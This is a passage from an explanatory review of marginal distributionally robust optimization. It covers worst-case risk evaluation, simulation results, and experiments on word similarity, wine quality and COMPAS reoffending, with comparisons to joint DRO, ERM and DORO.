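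The calculation uses the target data only to determine how common each X is in the target relative to the source. Both limits also allow Y given X to change. But without target labels, nobody can check from the data that the true target lies within these limits, a weakness they share with δ.

Like joint DRO, Kepplinger and Vidyashankar's method lets the adversary select cases by observed loss, so cases with noisy labels can still receive extra weight. Their finite-sample bounds apply to a simpler estimator whose weights don't depend on the loss, not to the full worst-case method.

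### Evaluating a finished model

Li and colleagues only estimate the worst-case risk of a finished model, which avoids the slow training rate and overfitting in deep networks. The error term in Theorem 2 contains L², and L must hold for every model in the class. A deep network that can memorize noisy labels may change its predictions sharply between similar cases, so L can be too large for the bound to be informative.

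Write μ̂ for their second model, which predicts the first model's loss, and Z for the attributes it uses, which may be all of the covariates or only a few. On the part of the data not used to fit μ̂, the estimate is

min over η of { (1/α) mean (μ̂(Z) − η)₊ + η } + mean [ τ̂(Z) (loss − μ̂(Z)) ]

where α is the group size and τ̂ is 1/α for the share α of cases with the highest predicted losses and 0 for the others. The data then switch roles, and the final estimate averages the results.

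The first part is the average predicted loss among the selected cases, and the second in effect replaces it with their average observed loss. Errors in μ̂ then matter only if they change which cases it selects. Small errors swap only cases close to the cut-off. Both the number of swaps and the effect of each one grow with the size of the errors, so the total effect grows roughly with the square of that size. If the errors in μ̂ shrink as n^(−1/3), their effect shrinks as n^(−2/3), faster than the ordinary sampling error of 1/√n.

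Li and colleagues prove that the estimate has an error of order 1/√n and valid confidence intervals if the largest error of μ̂ shrinks faster than n^(−1/3) and the conditional risks are smoothly distributed around the cut-off. No method can achieve this rate for μ̂ for every Lipschitz conditional risk, even with a single attribute, and more attributes make the problem harder. The evaluation therefore needs more smoothness than Theorem 2 assumes, or some other structure that lets μ̂ converge faster.

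A second bound holds for any sample size, and the complexity of μ̂ affects it only through μ̂'s error on new data. The bound includes the gap between the true conditional risk and the best approximation this type of model allows. This gap cannot be measured with only one label per case.

When μ̂ selects the wrong cases, the evaluation makes the model look safer than it is, because the selected group cannot have a higher average risk than the worst group of the same size. The training objective, by contrast, usually errs towards caution.

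The modeller can avoid choosing a group size in advance by setting the highest acceptable loss and finding the smallest α at which the worst-case risk does not exceed it. Li and colleagues call this value, α*, a certificate of robustness, and smaller values are better. With the four risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, an acceptable loss of 0.65 gives an α* of 50%. Every group that makes up at least half of the population then has an acceptable average loss, but some smaller groups do not.

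Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong tested the evaluation on models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, using data from 4,788 patients. A linear model did about as well as three alternatives even for the worst 5% of patients, but the loss for that group was up to six times the average.

In a second test, they compared four models that classify land use in satellite images, all with about 60% accuracy on images from 2002 to 2013. A version of DenseNet had the best average loss, but a model based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, had the best worst-case estimate. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was the most accurate, at 56% against 51% to 53% for the others, and at 38% against 31% to 33% on African images. Choosing by the worst-case estimate would therefore have selected the best model without using the later images, though the test covered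 only four models and one dataset.

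## Did it help the worst-served groups in experiments?

Duchi and colleagues compared marginal DRO with ERM and joint DRO in two simulations and on three real datasets, and they report gains in all five. The evidence is strongest in the simulations, where the true conditional risks are known, and weakest for predicting reoffending, the only task in which the groups consist of people.

### Simulations

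The main simulation extends the toy regression, with its 15% left-hand group, to 1, 10 or 50 covariates, only one of which affects the label. Duchi and colleagues trained the robust models with α₀ = 0.3 and measured the loss on the worst 5% of the population. They spread the covariates evenly over their range because the Wasserstein distance shrinks most slowly for such data, and that distance causes the slow rate in Theorem 2.

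With 1 or 10 covariates, marginal DRO did substantially better than the other methods with as few as 500 cases. With 50 covariates, it did worse than joint DRO at 100 cases but better than both joint DRO and ERM above 1,000. Theorem 2 gives little reason to expect this, since halving its error term with 50 covariates takes 2⁵¹ times as much data. But the theorem also covers much harder problems than fitting a linear model with one useful covariate.

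In the toy example, with one covariate and unlimited data, even a perfect method would cut the loss of the worst 5% by a little over a fifth. The formulas behind the example give this group a loss of 1.38 at the ERM slope of 0.66 and about 1.07 at the best slope, which is near 0.2.

Another test varied the size of the group used for scoring. Marginal DRO's loss stayed within 1.2 times that of an "oracle" model, while ERM and joint DRO had much higher losses for small groups. The paper defines the oracle as the model that minimizes the larger of the left and right groups' average losses. With one covariate, this model has a slope of about 0.63 and a loss of 1.36 on the worst 5%. ERM with unlimited data comes within 2% of that loss, so the factor of 1.2 is impressive only if the plotted oracle is a different model, optimized for each group size. Duchi and colleagues' 2019 draft reports the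 same factor but gives the true minority share in this test as 30% instead of 15%.

The second simulation adds an unrecorded variable, C, which ranges from −1 to 1 and replaces the random noise in the right-hand group. Duchi and colleagues trained models with α₀ = 0.1 and several assumed values of δ, the limit on how much hidden variables can change the conditional risk. They scored each model on the worst 5% for each value of C. Models that allowed for confounding had lower worst-case losses, and larger values of δ worked better for larger values of C. ERM did worse, as did joint DRO, the extreme case with unlimited δ, so a moderate allowance for hidden variables worked better than an unlimited one.

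### Word similarity

The first task with real data was to predict how similar people find two words. In the WS353 dataset, 13 people rate each word pair from 0 to 10. Duchi and colleagues represented each word by its GloVe vector, a list of numbers that reflects which other words it tends to appear with. They fitted a quadratic function of the difference between the two vectors to 1,989 individual ratings, with α₀ = 0.3. They tested the predictions against each pair's average rating.

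All three methods had low average errors, but on about 5% of the test pairs, ERM's errors were so large that its predictions were close to random. Joint DRO cut the error by nearly half, and marginal DRO cut it further. The 2019 draft reports 246 averaged test ratings, so the comparison at 5% involves only about 12 word pairs.

The test compares predictions with the average rating, which removes disagreement among raters from the score but not from marginal DRO's training objective. A pair on which people disagree has a high conditional risk even if the model predicts the average perfectly, so training may emphasize pairs on which the model already scores well. Marginal DRO did best despite this mismatch.

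But the task does not test whether the method can work with one label per case. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong entered every rating as a separate case in training, but the 1,989 ratings cover at most 353 pairs. Many cases therefore have exactly the same X, and the estimator automatically averages over their ratings. Loan records would rarely share exactly the same X.

### From red wine to white

The published paper added a wine experiment that tests a larger shift. Duchi and colleagues trained linear models on 1,500 red wines to predict quality scores from chemical measurements, then tested them on white wines. White wines are not a subpopulation of red wines, so the method's guarantees don't apply.

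There were no replicates, so the test used the average observed loss among the worst share of white wines. Joint DRO minimizes this same quantity, but on the training wines, which were a different kind. Marginal DRO with α₀ = 0.15 still beat joint DRO and ERM for every group size, at values of L/ε from 0.1 to 300. It also had the lowest average loss over all white wines.

The gain in average loss is surprising, because protecting a badly served minority of red wines has no obvious benefit for a typical white wine. Perhaps evening out losses between similar wines makes the model less sensitive to a few unusual reds. If so, the method helps here as a form of regularization, and one red-to-white test is weak evidence of how often that will happen.

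### Reoffending

The last experiment uses COMPAS, a dataset of people with criminal convictions, to predict who will reoffend after release. Duchi and colleagues trained linear models with logistic loss, a smooth substitute for zero-one loss, and set α₀ to 0.4. The covariates include ten yes-or-no variables such as race, sex and age group. For seven of these, both the yes and no groups had more than ten people, which the researchers considered enough to estimate error reasonably well.

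They divided the data at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and repeated this 100 times. For each of the seven variables, they recorded the higher of the two groups' error rates. The ERM column below gives this error in percent. The other columns give differences from ERM in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements. The last three columns appear only in the 2019 draft. Where both versions report a result, the figures differ by at most 0.7 points, and the table uses the published ones.

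| Split | ERM | Joint, p = 2 | Joint, p = 1 | Marginal, L = 0.001 | Marginal, L = 0.01 | Marginal, L = 10 (draft) | Marginal, L = 50 (draft) | Marginal, L = 100 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 ± 0.8 | +10.0 ± 2.0 | +5.8 ± 1.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 | −0.7 ± 0.7 | +1.0 ± 1.1 | +3.9 ± 1.2 | +8.2 ± 1.9 |
| Young | 44.6 ± 1.0 | +4.0 ± 1.7 | +1.2 ± 1.7 | +0.4 ± 1.1 | +1.4 ± 1.1 | −2.2 ± 1.3 | +0.1 ± 1.3 | +2.7 ± 1.5 |
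| Black | 37.7 ± 0.8 | +9.7 ± 1.7 | +5.2 ± 1.5 | −1.4 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 | +0.5 ± 1.1 | +3.7 ± 1.3 | +7.1 ± 1.6 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 ± 0.9 | +9.6 ± 1.8 | +7.4 ± 1.9 | −2.1 ± 0.9 | −1.7 ± 0.9 | +0.2 ± 1.1 | +3.1 ± 1.2 | +8.0 ± 1.8 |
| Other race | 37.9 ± 1.1 | +10.9 ± 2.3 | +6.6 ± 2.1 | −2.6 ± 1.1 | −2.4 ± 1.1 | −0.2 ± 1.3 | +4.3 ± 1.9 | +10.1 ± 2.2 |
| Female | 37.5 ± 0.9 | +9.2 ± 1.8 | +5.9 ± 1.7 | −1.9 ± 0.8 | −1.5 ± 0.8 | +0.1 ± 1.1 | +3.2 ± 1.3 | +7.8 ± 1.9 |
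| Misdemeanor | 37.6 ± 0.8 | +9.0 ± 1.6 | +5.1 ± 1.5 | −1.8 ± 0.7 | −1.5 ± 0.7 | +0.6 ± 1.1 | +3.6 ± 1.2 | +7.3 ± 1.6 |

Joint DRO did worse than ERM on every split, by 1.2 to 10.9 points. Marginal DRO at L = 0.001 ranged from 2.6 points better to 0.4 points worse. The margins of error reflect only variation among random divisions of the same dataset, so they understate how uncertain the results are for other people.

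ERM's worst-group error is between 37.5% and 37.9% on six of the splits and 44.6% on the other, "Young". The published marginal DRO models did better than ERM on every split except "Young", where a method for protecting badly served groups could help most.

Duchi and colleagues write that the largest error reduction, 3%, came on the young-versus-old split, but neither version of the table shows a reduction that large for "Young" or "Old". The closest published figure is the 2.6-point gain for "Other race", so the sentence may name the wrong group. The 2019 draft has the same sentence.

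In the draft, marginal DRO with L = 10 lowered the error for "Young" by 2.2 points, from 44.6%, the highest in the table, to 42.4%. The changes on the other six splits were all within their margins. This is the best result in either version for the worst-served group, but the published table omits it. The table also omits the results for L = 50 and L = 100, where marginal DRO did not beat ERM on any split.

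### Gains where the method should do nothing

The published gains come at L = 0.01 and L = 0.001, close to the point where marginal DRO should become ERM. If the table's L is the setting L/ε from the other experiments, then at p = 2 the adversary's weights for two people can differ by at most L times the distance between them. Two people who differ on all ten yes-or-no variables are √10, or about 3.2, apart, so at L = 0.001 their weights can differ by only about 0.3% of the average weight. Other covariates would have to differ by hundreds to allow much reweighting.

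Such small changes in the weights can hardly account for gains of one or two points. The results also improve on all seven splits as L falls from 0.01 to 0.001, although the difference from ERM should shrink. The paper notes that L = 0 gives ERM but doesn't explain the gains when L is close to 0.

One possible cause is the fitting procedure. Duchi and colleagues gave every model the same ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, and chose its strength to suit ERM. With L near 0 and η below the average loss, the marginal objective is roughly 2.5 × (average loss − η) + η. If gradient descent stopped while η was still too low, the loss would count 2.5 times as much relative to the penalty, and the result would be ERM with weaker regularization. This is a guess, but running ERM with several ridge penalties could test it.

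### Tuning that needs the missing labels

Marginal DRO's performance depends heavily on L, and the experiments show no reliable way to choose it from data with one label per case. In the main simulation, Duchi and colleagues chose L/ε using 1,000 held-out cases with 100 labels each, or 100,000 labels in total, although marginal DRO's advantage appeared with as few as 500 training cases. A modeller with that many replicates could train the replicate estimator on them directly, but the paper does not compare the two approaches.

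The word task also used replicates to choose L. For wine, the choice of L mattered little because marginal DRO did better over the whole range. For reoffending, the paper calls 0.01 and 0.001 appropriate values but gives no rule for choosing them before testing.

Ordinary held-out data don't solve the problem of choosing L. Selecting it by average loss favors models similar to those trained with ERM, and selecting it by the worst observed losses means using the joint DRO criterion again. The evaluation procedure of Li, Namkoong and Xia, which estimates conditional risks with a second model, could in principle provide a better score.

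The comparison also put joint DRO at a disadvantage, because it had no setting comparable to L and used a ridge penalty that suited ERM. *Contextures* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that DRO methods overfit easily and usually need either much stronger regularization than ERM or early stopping. Joint DRO might have lost by less on the reoffending data if its penalty had been chosen separately.

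### Evidence from related methods

Several other studies test robust training, but they use joint DRO or groups the modeller already knows, so they are only indirect evidence about marginal DRO. The main ones date from 2021 to 2023.

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used hospital records to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions. Their largest dataset covered 212,140 patients. They grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, and tried five forms of DRO that minimize the loss of the worst known group. They also tried separate models for each group, balanced sampling, and choosing models by their worst-group performance. No approach consistently beat ERM trained on the pooled data, and the simpler alternatives typically did better than DRO.

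If robust training gains little when the groups are known, it is unlikely to gain more when they are hidden. But Pfohl and colleagues mainly used flexible models and large datasets, and they warn that robust training might help with simpler models or smaller samples. A flexible model can often fit two groups at once, whereas the straight line in the toy regression has to compromise between them. Similarly, in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), known-group DRO did little or nothing to reduce the loss of accuracy on shifted data for three strong models across five tasks, though it may help weaker ones. Judging by both studies, a benefit is most plausible for simple models like the linear and quadratic ones that Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong used on their real datasets.

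*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested two versions of joint DRO on COMPAS, among other datasets. With a small neural network, accuracy for the worst of four overlapping groups was 68.8% under ERM and 68.2% and 67.3% under the two versions of joint DRO. After the researchers removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training cases that ERM fitted worst, joint DRO became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, joint DRO's performance fell sharply again, while ERM's changed only slightly.

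Zhai and colleagues call the removed cases outliers. Error rates were about 31%, so many of these cases were presumably accurate records of people who did something unlikely given their covariates. Marginal DRO is meant to stop such cases from dominating training. The experiment therefore supports Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong's criticism of joint DRO, but does not test marginal DRO.

It also raises doubts about the ERM baseline in the paper's COMPAS table. The four groups included men and women, so the error for the worse-served sex was at most 31.2%. Duchi and colleagues report 37.5% for ERM on the same split, and marginal DRO at L = 0.001 lowers it only to 35.6%. The two studies prepared the data differently and used different models, and Zhai and colleagues selected their models on their test data. Still, the six-point gap suggests that a better-fitted ERM model might have eliminated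 marginal DRO's advantage.

Joint DRO did much better at recognizing blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The two versions raised worst-group accuracy from 53.9% to 66.4% and 67.8%, while average accuracy fell from 95.0% to about 83%. The photograph largely determines the correct label in this task, so there is little label noise to distort joint DRO's training, and marginal DRO would offer less additional benefit.

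Zhai and colleagues proposed a remedy, DORO, which ignores a small share of the cases with the highest losses at each training step. On CelebA, the better version reached 72.2% for the worst group and 92.9% on average. But a small group with high losses can look just like outliers, so DORO may ignore the people it should protect. It also has a tuning problem like the one with L. Zhai and colleagues used group labels to select models in their experiments, and found selection very hard without them.

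Newer work mostly continues in this direction. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes DORO's guarantees for relying on assumptions about the model's losses instead of the data. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) protects high-loss groups and limits the effect of outliers in models that predict the time until an event. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that a different method for hidden groups improved results for the worst-served ones. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no independent test of marginal DRO.
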